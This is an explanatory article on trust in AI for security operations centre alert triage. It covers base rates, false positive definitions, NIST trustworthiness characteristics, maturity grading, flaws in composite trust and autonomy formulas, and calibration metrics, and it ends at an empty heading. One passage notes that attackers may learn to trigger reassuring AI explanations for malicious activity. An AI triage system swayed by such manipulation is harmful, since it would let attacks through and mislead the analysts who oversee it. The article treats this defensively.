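# Trust-aware AI in security operations: defining trustworthiness, measuring it and deciding when to act on it

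## What does it mean to trust an AI system in security operations?

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The tools generate alerts, short records of activity that matched a rule or looked unusual. Most alerts need no response, and large organisations receive far more than their staff can examine carefully. Some SOCs therefore use AI to sort alerts, gather evidence about the suspicious ones and sometimes block an account or disconnect a machine from the network. Some of these systems are classifiers, which attach a label or score to each alert. Others are language-model agents that can search logs, query other tools and write up an investigation.

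Small surveys differ on how widely security teams use machine learning. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), only two of the 20 practitioners surveyed used tools based on it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid) surveyed 58 security professionals and found extensive use of machine learning for sorting alerts.

### One alert, from detection to containment

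In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. One attack they reconstructed followed the usual steps. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later, they downloaded three files to it, then used it to scan other machines and try passwords on them.

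Software handles detection. Sensors compare activity on the network and on individual machines with stored rules, and a central system (security information and event management, or SIEM) collects and correlates the results. This intrusion set off about 1,100 network alerts, 1,069 of them for a single run of login attempts on web servers. People have chosen the rules, but nobody approves individual alerts at this stage. Activity that matches no rule produces no alert, so the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period the data covers.

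Alert triage is the first decision on an alert: whether to close it or escalate it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and proactively search for threats. Software can take over part of the triage. A filter that suppresses an alert before it reaches the queue has in effect closed it. Analysts draw on knowledge that seldom appears in the alert. One person interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues recalled a flood of odd network traffic from a new security tool that another team had deployed without telling the SOC.

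Investigation establishes what happened and how far it spread. At the supercomputing centre, analysts opened a ticket and confirmed that the download was malicious. This work is slow and mostly manual. The centre's investigations after an attack lasted 53 days on average, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst to investigate.

Containment means limiting the attack. Here the analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, suspended related servers and cut off access to the database. Permission to take such actions varies widely. Since 2020 the centre has also run a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind some alerts in real time. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes software that executes playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that can include isolating a machine or revoking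 a user's access. By contrast, a lead analyst at a company that monitors networks for customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify a customer but had no authority to shut down communications. Containment in that SOC would still depend on the customer, however accurate an AI system became.

Research on SOCs reflects this variety. In their survey, Tariq and colleagues (2025) sort the literature into automation, augmentation and collaboration, according to how software and analysts divide the work. Ndichu and colleagues regard this survey as the closest in scope to their own.

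### Ten thousand alerts, ten attacks

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. The volume is realistic, since *Fatemeh Jalalvand*, a CSIRO profile of a researcher at the Australian science agency, gives more than 10,000 alerts a day as an example of what organisations receive. The base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks before any model has judged them, is 0.1%.

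Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and that a classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the benign alerts. It flags about 109 alerts, of which nine, or one in 12, are attacks. Its accuracy is 99%, but a program that closed every alert unread would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with the formal version of this point, the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces more false alarms than hits. The classifier may still be worth having, since 109 alerts are a manageable day's work and 10,000 are not, but its accuracy is almost no help in deciding how to treat any one of the 109.

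Real SOCs can face worse odds. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day at a nine-member SOC, and could link only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. One attack can produce a thousand alerts, as the database intrusion shows, so the number of separate attacks was even smaller (11 in about four years). The data come from one research facility with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Still, few such measurements exist, because SOCs rarely release their logs.

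Most other evidence on overload comes from practitioners' own reports. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed; 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* covers a larger survey, run by Vectra AI, in which 1,450 security professionals reported that 63% of alerts went unaddressed. Because Vectra AI sells detection tools and the respondents were estimating their own workload, the survey is better evidence that many alerts go unaddressed than it is for the exact percentage.

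### Where "99% false positives" comes from

A false positive is benign activity that a person or tool treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack treated as benign. Papers on AI in the SOC often open with a very high false positive rate. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, write that up to 99% of alerts can be false positives, then some pages later give a figure of up to 80%.

The best-known 99% figure for false positives is in the title of a study by Alahmadi and colleagues. It was an estimate by one of 21 interviewees, and nobody checked it against logs. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," a lead analyst said, adding that the team still had to look at them all. The researchers asked interviewees what they meant by the term and concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of what one of them called benign triggers, alerts that fired correctly on activity with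 a legitimate business reason. For example, if a rule looks for vulnerable versions of Java and a company knowingly runs an old version, the alert is accurate and the company ignores it. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many alerts needed no action, and a poor guide to how often the tools were wrong.

In the measured data, the false positive rate depends heavily on how a false positive is defined. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of alerts at the supercomputing centre as benign triggers and at least 27% as attack attempts, which are malicious but failed. For these same alerts, the rate is 99.99% if everything short of a successful attack counts as a false positive, at most 73% if failed attempts count as true detections, and at most about 24% if benign triggers are also not counted as errors. Definitions may also explain some of the gap between the 99% and the 46% that Vectra AI's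 *Alert fatigue explained* attributes to a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia, though a vendor's summary of another company's report is weak evidence.

An AI classifier learns from labels that analysts or researchers have assigned, and Yang and colleagues argue that benign triggers and failed attempts act as noise in those labels. A model can be good at recognising hostile traffic but poor at picking out what needs a response, and an evaluation won't show this unless it measures the two tasks separately.

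### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

"Trust" has several everyday meanings that a SOC has to distinguish. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, attribute trustworthiness to the AI system and trust to the user. Trustworthiness is how well the system does a stated task under stated conditions. The task and conditions matter because a classifier that is excellent at spotting password guessing on office laptops may be useless on factory equipment.

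Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when it could be wrong. Steinmetz and colleagues take the element of risk from Mayer and colleagues (1995), in which the user is vulnerable to a wrong result and decides whether to accept that vulnerability based on their expectations of the system. Reliance is whether the person follows or overrides the system's output.

The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target shows that trustworthiness, trust and reliance do not always go together. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a detection tool that Target had bought some months earlier caught the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where the team took no action. The tool worked this time, but one correct alarm does not make it trustworthy, because trustworthiness depends on its record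 across everything it has classified. Staff seem to have had limited trust in the tool, because they had switched off a function that would have deleted the malicious file automatically, a common precaution that Alahmadi and colleagues attribute to distrust after many false positives. The two teams also differed in how far they relied on the same alarm. The inaction in Minneapolis does not establish distrust, since people also ignore alarms they believe when they lack the time or permission to act. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the team may have been sceptical.

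Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea to research on industrial automation that aimed to help operators decide when to rely on a machine, including Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). According to Benk and Sokol, Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, added that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An analyst who trusts an accurate classifier because its interface looks professional trusts it the right amount only by luck. If an update makes the classifier worse but doesn't change the interface, the analyst will trust it just as much as before.

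Benk and Sokol think that the field overuses the concept of calibrated trust. To say whether trust is calibrated, someone must know which outputs were correct, and the goals and options must stay fixed while the person decides. They also point out that experiments usually measure trust by counting how often people follow the system's advice, but this measures reliance. In a SOC, the concept fits triage fairly well if the team has settled whether a benign trigger counts as an error. Triage has two options, and the correct answer often becomes known eventually. The concept fits less well in the middle of an intrusion, when the team may still be working out what the attacker wants and which systems it can shut down without serious disruption.

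### What misplaced trust costs

The classifier described earlier flags 109 alerts a day and closes the other 9,891, one of which is an attack. A team that over-trusts it never checks the closed alerts and misses an attack every day. If the team also lets the system isolate the machine behind each flag, the system disconnects up to 100 uncompromised machines a day. A team that under-trusts the classifier rechecks every closed alert. At one minute each, this takes about 165 hours, a full day's work for more than 20 analysts, to find one attack. A sensible policy is probably somewhere in between, such as checking a sample of the closed alerts and requiring approval before the system isolates an important machine.

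A false positive takes up an analyst's time with an unnecessary investigation. A missed attack may do no harm, if the attacker fails later on, or it may lead to a breach. The average breach cost $4.88 million, according to IBM's estimate for 2024, which Ndichu and colleagues quote. When containment is automatic, however, a false positive can stop a business from working. Alahmadi and colleagues give this as the reason most SOCs are reluctant to let software act alone.

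Overload can push the same team in both directions. A long run of false alarms teaches analysts to discount the next one, which is under-trust if the next one is real. Yet Ndichu and colleagues also list the habits by which tired analysts cope: blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and leaning too heavily on the severity scores that the tools assign. The last of these is over-trust, and it comes from having no time to check. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, is a related problem that can arise without any overload.)

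### Two kinds of calibration and three kinds of "trust-aware"

"Calibration" also has a statistical sense. A system has probability calibration when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the alerts it scores at 20% turn out to be attacks. This property depends only on scores and outcomes, unlike calibrated trust, which is a relation between a person and a system.

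Probability calibration and calibrated trust can each exist without the other. A program that gives every alert in the running example a score of 0.1% has perfect probability calibration, since 10 in 10,000 alerts are attacks, but it is worthless for triage because identical scores can't be used to rank alerts. An analyst with calibrated trust would ignore it. Conversely, if an analyst has learned that a tool is right about half the time when it reports 90%, the tool's scores are badly calibrated, but the analyst's trust in them may be exactly right.

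"Trust-aware" is also ambiguous. Some writers apply it to a system that estimates its own reliability, for instance by attaching a probability to each label or by marking inputs unlike anything in its training data. In human-robot interaction, it can mean a system that estimates how far its operator trusts it and chooses its actions accordingly. The phrase can also describe a decision process that takes trust signals as inputs. A trust signal is any measured quantity that helps to decide how far to rely on one output. Decision processes are the main subject here because a SOC has to use each score to decide whether to close the alert, pass it to a person or contain the threat.

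Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) give a small worked example in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. Their procedure calibrates a classifier's probability score, labels the result as more or less uncertain, and recommends escalation once the probability passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If it is ten times worse, the threshold is about 9%.

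A SOC that closes alerts scoring below a threshold needs a system that can estimate its own reliability, because the threshold only works if the scores are accurate. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 5% to a group of alerts, a fifth of which are attacks. If the threshold is above 5%, the SOC will follow its policy and close them all, including the attacks.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their procedure by simulation on a public set of network traffic, with no real analysts involved. They report that misaligned displays of confidence increase the number of missed attacks, but much of that result follows from the thresholds chosen for the comparison. The simulated analyst who sees only a label escalates at a score of 50%, while the one who sees uncorrected confidence escalates at 70%. Raising the threshold on the same scores can never catch more attacks. The simulation illustrates how over-trust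 in a low score would lead to missed attacks. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether real analysts set their thresholds this way.

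## Which properties make a system trustworthy, and can they be put into one score?

A classifier can sort alerts accurately and still leak employees' data, fail when a log source goes down or give reasons that nobody can check. A SOC must decide which properties matter for the task before it can judge how trustworthy a system is. One starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

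### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so the right-hand column below gives only examples of what a SOC could measure in an alert-triage system.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible measurement for alert triage |
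|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use, and keeps meeting them over time | Share of attacks it catches and share of its flags that are attacks, on the SOC's own recent alerts, by week and type of alert |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Number of uncompromised machines that it disconnects, with a separate count for hospital or factory equipment |
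| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks, withstands unexpected events and fails gracefully | Share of attacks it still catches when testers alter the text in logs or switch off a log source |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Share of closed alerts for which an auditor can recover the model version, the input data and the owner of the rule |
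| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean | How much a score changes when testers remove the evidence that the explanation cites |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects confidentiality and people's control over information about them | Amount of employee data that leaves the organisation, and number of people who can read it |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its errors do not fall unjustly on particular groups | False positive rate by office, job and working hours |

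NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so good documentation cannot make up for a triage tool that misses most attacks. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. Without transparency, people will struggle to find out whether a system is accurate or secure, though transparency does not guarantee either.

Validity is hard to measure in a SOC because attacks are rare. NIST asks for test data that represent the conditions of expected use, which for triage means the SOC's own alerts. Over about four years, network alerts at the supercomputing centre could have revealed at most seven successful attacks. If a triage tool had caught six of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 42% to more than 99%. Simulated attacks can supply more cases if they resemble real ones.

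The table's test for explanations removes evidence, because an explanation can sound sensible without describing how the model reached its score. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that the explanations language models give after producing an output often don't match how they produced it. Asking analysts whether the explanations are helpful would not detect this mismatch.

Fairness has a practical meaning in a SOC too. If a model learned what normal logins look like from staff who work office hours, it may flag night-shift workers more often. If the SOC also locks flagged accounts automatically, those workers will lose access more often than their colleagues.

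NIST expects the characteristics to conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. In triage, removing user names from the logs protects staff privacy but also removes evidence about whose account behaved oddly. NIST offers no formula for resolving these conflicts, but asks organisations to do so openly and give reasons that fit the context.

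### Newer NIST guidance for security teams

The 2023 framework covers AI in general, and NIST is revising it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers cybersecurity in particular. According to NIST, it has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Alert triage belongs to the second area.

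The guidance is still a draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held online working sessions in April and May, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the wording to an executive order that tells federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". The guidance's scope includes ordinary machine-learning tools.

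Two publications from November 2026 are also relevant to triage systems. NIST (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, focused on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. A SOC could use it to choose tests for the "secure and resilient" row. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on how organisations should handle incidents that involve AI, including plans to update NIST's incident response guide. MeriTalk's article on that report, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, points out that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, so security and validity need separate measurements.

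### Grading how much is known

A SOC that buys a triage tool may receive little more than an accuracy figure. The Trust Calibration Maturity Model is a way to record what people have and haven't found out about a system. Steinmetz and colleagues developed it at Sandia National Laboratories with co-authors from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Virginia Tech. Its five dimensions are performance characterisation, bias and robustness quantification, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Privacy and accountability come under safety and security. Usability, meaning how well the interface, training and documentation serve users, has no separate entry in NIST's list.

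Each dimension gets a level from 1 to 4. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that would help a user decide how far to trust the system. Level 2 requires basic steps and level 3 systematic analysis. Level 4 requires a comprehensive assessment that includes the people working with the system. For performance, this means:

- Level 1: nobody knows how well the system performs.
- Level 2: someone has measured it on a task similar to the intended one.
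- Level 3: someone has measured it systematically on the intended task and estimated the uncertainty in at least one way.
- Level 4: the assessment covers every relevant aspect of performance, and includes how well users do their own work with the system's help.

A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level. Each grade applies to one task, so a tool that sorts both phishing emails and network alerts may need two sets of grades. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most systems and say a lower level will often be the right target.

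Suppose a SOC buys the classifier from the earlier example, and the vendor runs the model on its own servers. The grades might look like this:

| Dimension | Level | Reason | What the next level would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 3 | The SOC tested the tool on three months of its own alerts and calculated margins of error | Measure how well analysts triage with the tool, and trace the sources of uncertainty |
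| Bias and robustness | 1 | The SOC compared error rates on laptops and servers, but tested no form of robustness | Run at least one robustness test, for example with a log source missing |
| Transparency | 1 | The tool lists the evidence behind each score, but the vendor keeps the model private | Get enough access to examine how the model works |
| Safety and security | 2 | The vendor has basic safeguards that the SOC can't verify, and can read the alerts | Have testers attack the tool, use defences run by trusted parties, keep alerts confidential and learn where the training data came from |
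| Usability | 2 | The interface and manual meet some of the analysts' needs | Run formal usability tests, complete the training material and collect feedback |

The tool gets level 3 for performance even though typically 11 out of 12 of its flags are false alarms. It would still get level 3 if it caught only four of the ten daily attacks instead of nine, because the SOC would know its detection rate just as precisely. A better tool would get level 2 if its vendor had tested it only on public data. Steinmetz and colleagues state that high maturity means confidence in the measurement, not high performance. A buyer therefore needs to see the test results alongside the grades.

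Their own examples show the same thing. They graded PhaseNet, a model that picks out earthquake signals, at level 3 for performance because its recall (the share of true signals it finds) was 0.80 ± 0.05 in tests on Italian data. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, got level 2 for performance on nuclear science questions because its strong results came from general benchmarks. It scored higher than PhaseNet on usability (3 against 1) but lower on transparency (1 against 2).

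Requiring a system to meet every criterion makes the grades strict but coarse. The hypothetical tool gets level 1 for bias and robustness despite a useful comparison of laptops and servers, and a tool that nobody had examined would get the same grade. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest noting any higher-level criteria that a system meets, which would show the difference. They concede that some of the criteria are subjective. The scorer should be an expert who knows the system well, which for a commercial tool may mean someone who works for the vendor. Their paper demonstrates the scoring on two systems but does not test whether seeing the grades helps users calibrate their trust.

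### Trust as a weighted average

Five grades are still too many for some purposes. A program that decides whether to act on an alert needs a rule that turns several measurements into one decision, and Mohsin and colleagues propose a formula that could supply part of it. They define trust as

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Here T is trust, E is explainability, P is the system's performance history and U is its uncertainty, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1 and determine how much each property counts. The definition does not fix their values.

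Mohsin and colleagues describe trust as an analyst's confidence in the AI, but E, P and U all describe the system. An analyst who ignores an excellent tool and one who follows it blindly would therefore have the same T. Because the formula cannot detect miscalibrated trust, T makes more sense as a score for trustworthiness.

Even on that reading, the formula lets good explanations offset poor performance. With equal weights, a well-explained tool with a mediocre record (E = 0.9, P = 0.5, U = 0.1) gets a T of 0.77, while an accurate tool with weak explanations (E = 0.3, P = 0.95, U = 0.2) gets 0.68. A SOC that used T to choose between them would pick the tool with the much worse record.

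A SOC could correct this by giving performance more weight. If the other two terms share the remaining weight equally, the accurate tool scores higher once the weight on performance passes about 0.44. But changing the weights only changes how much the other terms can make up for poor performance. With equal weights, a tool that was wrong every time (P = 0) still gets a T of 0.67 if it explains itself perfectly and reports no uncertainty.

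The uncertainty term U can also mislead. If U comes from the model's own confidence, a model that is confidently wrong has a low U, which raises T. Evaluators have to check the model's probability calibration before a low U can count in its favour.

T also depends on what P measures. In the running example, the classifier has an accuracy of 99%, it catches 90% of attacks, and 8% of its flags are attacks. Each of these is a reasonable summary of past performance on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, switching P from accuracy to the share of flags that are attacks lowers T by 0.30, more than three times the gap in T between the well-explained tool and the accurate one. Explainability has no standard unit, so two organisations that each report E = 0.9 may have measured different things.

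### From trust to autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues use T to calculate how much the system may do without a person:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, from 0 (people do everything) to 1 (the system acts alone). C is the task's complexity, R is its risk, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, all between 0 and 1. The first bracket is a penalty for complex and risky tasks, and the penalty shrinks as trust rises. Human involvement, H, is 1 − A. Mohsin and colleagues match ranges of A to five autonomy levels, from manual work to nearly independent operation.

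The formula behaves sensibly in the middle of its range. With both weights at 0.5, a task of maximum complexity and risk, and T = 0.2, it gives A = 0.2, so people do most of the work. It goes wrong at the extremes:

- **No trust, easy task.** If T = 0, C = R = 0.2 and both weights are 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 and A is 0.8. This falls in the range where the system acts by itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases.
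- **Full trust, dangerous task.** If T = 1, the penalty disappears and A is 1, whatever the complexity and risk. The system could disconnect a hospital's network on its own authority.
- **Full weights, no trust.** If both weights are 1, C = R = 1 and T = 0, then A is −1 and human involvement is 2. Neither value has any meaning on a scale from 0 to 1.

Requiring λ₁ and λ₂ to add up to no more than 1 easily prevents the negative result. The result for the untrusted system is more serious. On an easy, low-risk task, the formula would give a system with T = 0 an autonomy of 0.8 even if the SOC knew the system was unreliable. Trust arguably matters less when little can go wrong, as might be true of closing duplicate alerts. But the result also conflicts with Mohsin and colleagues' own examples. They list blocking a known malicious address as a task for high autonomy (0.8 to 1.0), and say that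 delegating it safely requires high trust.

The flaws in the two formulas also compound. The tool that is always wrong but explains itself perfectly has a T of 0.67. On the same easy task, with λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.5, its autonomy is 0.93, within the range for full autonomy.

A different formula would avoid some of these problems. For example, A = T(1 − λ₁C − λ₂R), with the two weights adding up to no more than 1, gives an untrusted system no autonomy and still penalizes risk even when trust is complete. The trade-offs inside T would remain.

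Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, a language-model assistant tried out in exercises on a simulated port with 4 attackers and 10 defenders. They report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35% and that investigations took one hour instead of three. Analysts checked everything at first and gave the assistant more freedom as it proved accurate. This is some evidence that the assistant was useful in the exercises, but it does not test the formulas. The case study gives no values for T or A, so readers cannot tell whether using the formulas would have given the assistant the same freedom at the same time.

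### The case for a single score

Some composite scores may still be useful despite the faults of these formulas. A single number is easy to communicate, which helps when a security manager has to explain a purchase to people who will not read a technical evaluation. Steinmetz and colleagues built their maturity model partly because existing frameworks were long papers that developers and users found hard to apply. A score is also easy to track, and a sudden fall would at least give a SOC a reason to look more closely.

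A better argument for a single score is that it helps buyers compare products. If one product is more accurate and another protects privacy better, the buyer has to weigh accuracy against privacy to rank them. People who do this in their heads may change the weights from one product to the next without noticing. Using a formula requires them to write the weights down, so colleagues can dispute them. This fits NIST's request that organisations settle trade-offs openly.

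However, adding properties together only makes sense if more of one compensates for less of another. Hours of work meet this condition, so a SOC can add the hours that analysts spend on false alarms to the hours they spend repairing damage from missed attacks, then subtract any hours that clear explanations save during investigations. E, P and 1 − U have no common unit, so the weights in T have to serve as exchange rates that nobody has measured.

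### Profiles and minimum requirements

The simplest alternative is a profile, which reports each measurement separately. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual preprint without experiments, proposes one for SOCs. It includes:

- how closely the model's stated probabilities match outcomes
- how well the model performs when it can decline to answer
- how useful analysts find the explanations for a particular decision
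- how often analysts override the system, and why
- how long decisions take and what the errors cost

Reporting a tool's override rate and error rate separately helps explain why analysts override it. A high override rate could mean that the tool is bad or that analysts distrust a good one. If the error rate is low, distrust is the likelier explanation, and retraining the model would probably not help. A weighted average of the two rates would not distinguish these explanations.

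A profile also makes some kinds of manipulation easier to spot. According to the preprint, attackers may learn to trigger reassuring explanations for malicious activity. If a SOC calculated T for each alert, such an attacker could raise the score without changing the attack. A profile keeps the measurements separate, so an analyst could see a benign explanation beside conflicting evidence from another source.

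Profiles leave the final judgement to the reader, who may just add up the numbers. Adding the five maturity grades gives ChatGPT 10 points and PhaseNet 8, although only PhaseNet had been tested systematically on its intended task. These totals mean little because the two systems do different jobs and the grades are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

Setting a minimum requirement for each property gives a clear decision and prevents strength in one property from making up for weakness in another. Before letting a tool close alerts without review, a SOC might require it to catch at least 90% of attacks, pass alerts to a person when a log source fails, and let an auditor recover the reason for every closure. A tool that fails any of these requirements would only advise, however good its explanations are. The SOC could then choose the tool with the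 lowest expected cost from those that pass.

This approach fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but a SOC should not judge tools only by their lowest value. Of the two hypothetical tools, the well-explained one would score 0.5 (its performance) and the accurate one 0.3 (its explanations), so the tool with the worse record would again rank higher. NIST also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A tool that groups duplicate alerts may need hardly any explanation, while one that locks accounts may need a lot. The SOC therefore has to set a separate minimum for each property and task.

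Minimums also have drawbacks. If the minimum is 90%, a tool that catches 89% of attacks fails and one that catches 91% passes, though they are almost equally good. Checking whether a tool meets a minimum can also take more evidence than a SOC has. To show with 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 90% of attacks, testers must see it catch 29 attacks without a miss, or 45 out of 46. The supercomputing centre would need more than 15 years to collect 29 real intrusions that its network alerts could reveal. Most SOCs would have to run such a test largely on simulated attacks, or set a minimum that they can check with the cases they have.

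## When does a confidence score mean what it says?

Many triage tools attach a score between 0 and 1 to each alert, and analysts may naturally read 0.9 as a 90% chance of an attack. That reading is right only if the tool has probability calibration. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, define this for a classifier f as

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every score p that the classifier gives. X is the alert, and Y is 1 for an attack and 0 for benign activity. In words, among the alerts with a score of p, a share p are attacks. The condition is about groups, because a single alert either is an attack or isn't, and one benign alert with a score of 0.9 proves nothing. To check calibration, a SOC has to collect many alerts with similar scores and find out what each of them was.

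### Measuring calibration on 20 alerts

Suppose analysts investigate 20 alerts until they are sure which ones are attacks, and they find six. That is a far higher share than in a real queue, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Alerts | Attacks | Share that are attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of alerts that were attacks on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. These three points lie below it, so the tool overstates the risk at every level. Real tools give many scores, so evaluators usually sort the alerts into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin.

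Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

ECE = (10/20)(0.1) + (5/20)(0.2) + (5/20)(0.1) = 0.125

Some papers calculate a different quantity under the same name. They compare the model's confidence in its preferred label with how often that label is right, so an alert with a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that it is benign. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) calls it unfortunate that this multi-class definition is used on two-class problems. For the 20 alerts, this method would put the scores of 0.1 and 0.9 in the same bin. The tool is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, so the errors partly cancel and the result falls to 0.075. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns about this kind of cancellation in any metric with fixed bins.

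The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome. An alert with a confidence score of 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is an attack and 0.81 if it is benign. The three groups add 0.10, 1.40 and 0.85, and dividing the total by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.118. Lower is better. If the tool had given each group its true share of attacks (0, 0.4 and 0.8), the Brier score would still be 0.100, because two of the groups mix attacks with benign alerts. Most of the Brier score therefore reflects how well the tool separates the two rather than how well it is calibrated.

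Log loss, a third common measure, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An attack given a score of p adds −ln(p) to the total, which is 6.9 when p is 0.001. The same mistake adds just under 1 to the Brier total, and no single mistake can add more than 1.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Ranking attacks above benign alerts is a separate ability, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign alert, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table below compares four ways of scoring the same 20 alerts, treating each distinct score as its own bin.

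| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Original divided by ten | 0.92 | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| True share of each group (0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Base rate for every alert (0.3) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 |

Dividing the scores by ten does not change their order, so an analyst working down the queue would notice no difference. But the new scores are very poor probabilities, with a worse Brier score than a program that gives every alert 0.3. Like the constant score of 0.1% in the running example, the constant 0.3 is perfectly calibrated here but useless for triage, yet ranking by ECE alone would put it joint first.

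*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that raise an alert's score when, for example, many different detection rules have fired on the same machine within an hour. On one simulated company network, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from attacks, and the combined score put 43 of the 44 in the top 10% of the queue. But each component of the score is scaled to average about 0.5, while only 0.5% of those alerts came from attacks. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities would overestimate the average risk about a hundredfold. The scaling does no harm as long as analysts use the scores only to sort alerts.

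### What 99% detection means when attacks are rare

Return to the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks, and give it a better classifier than before. It now catches 99% of attacks and still wrongly flags 1% of benign alerts. That makes about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(attack | flag) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

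Only about 9% of the alarms are real. Someone who expects 99% is confusing the share of attacks that the classifier flags with the share of its alarms that are real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a hypothetical computer installation that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all of these records, it could wrongly flag at most one benign record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these numbers and said that future work should measure them, but their exact values don't affect the main conclusion that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can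 be when attacks are this rare.

In the running example, increasing the detection rate from 90% to 99% raises the share of alarms that are real only from 8.3% to 9.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about 50%.

### Correcting a score for a different base rate

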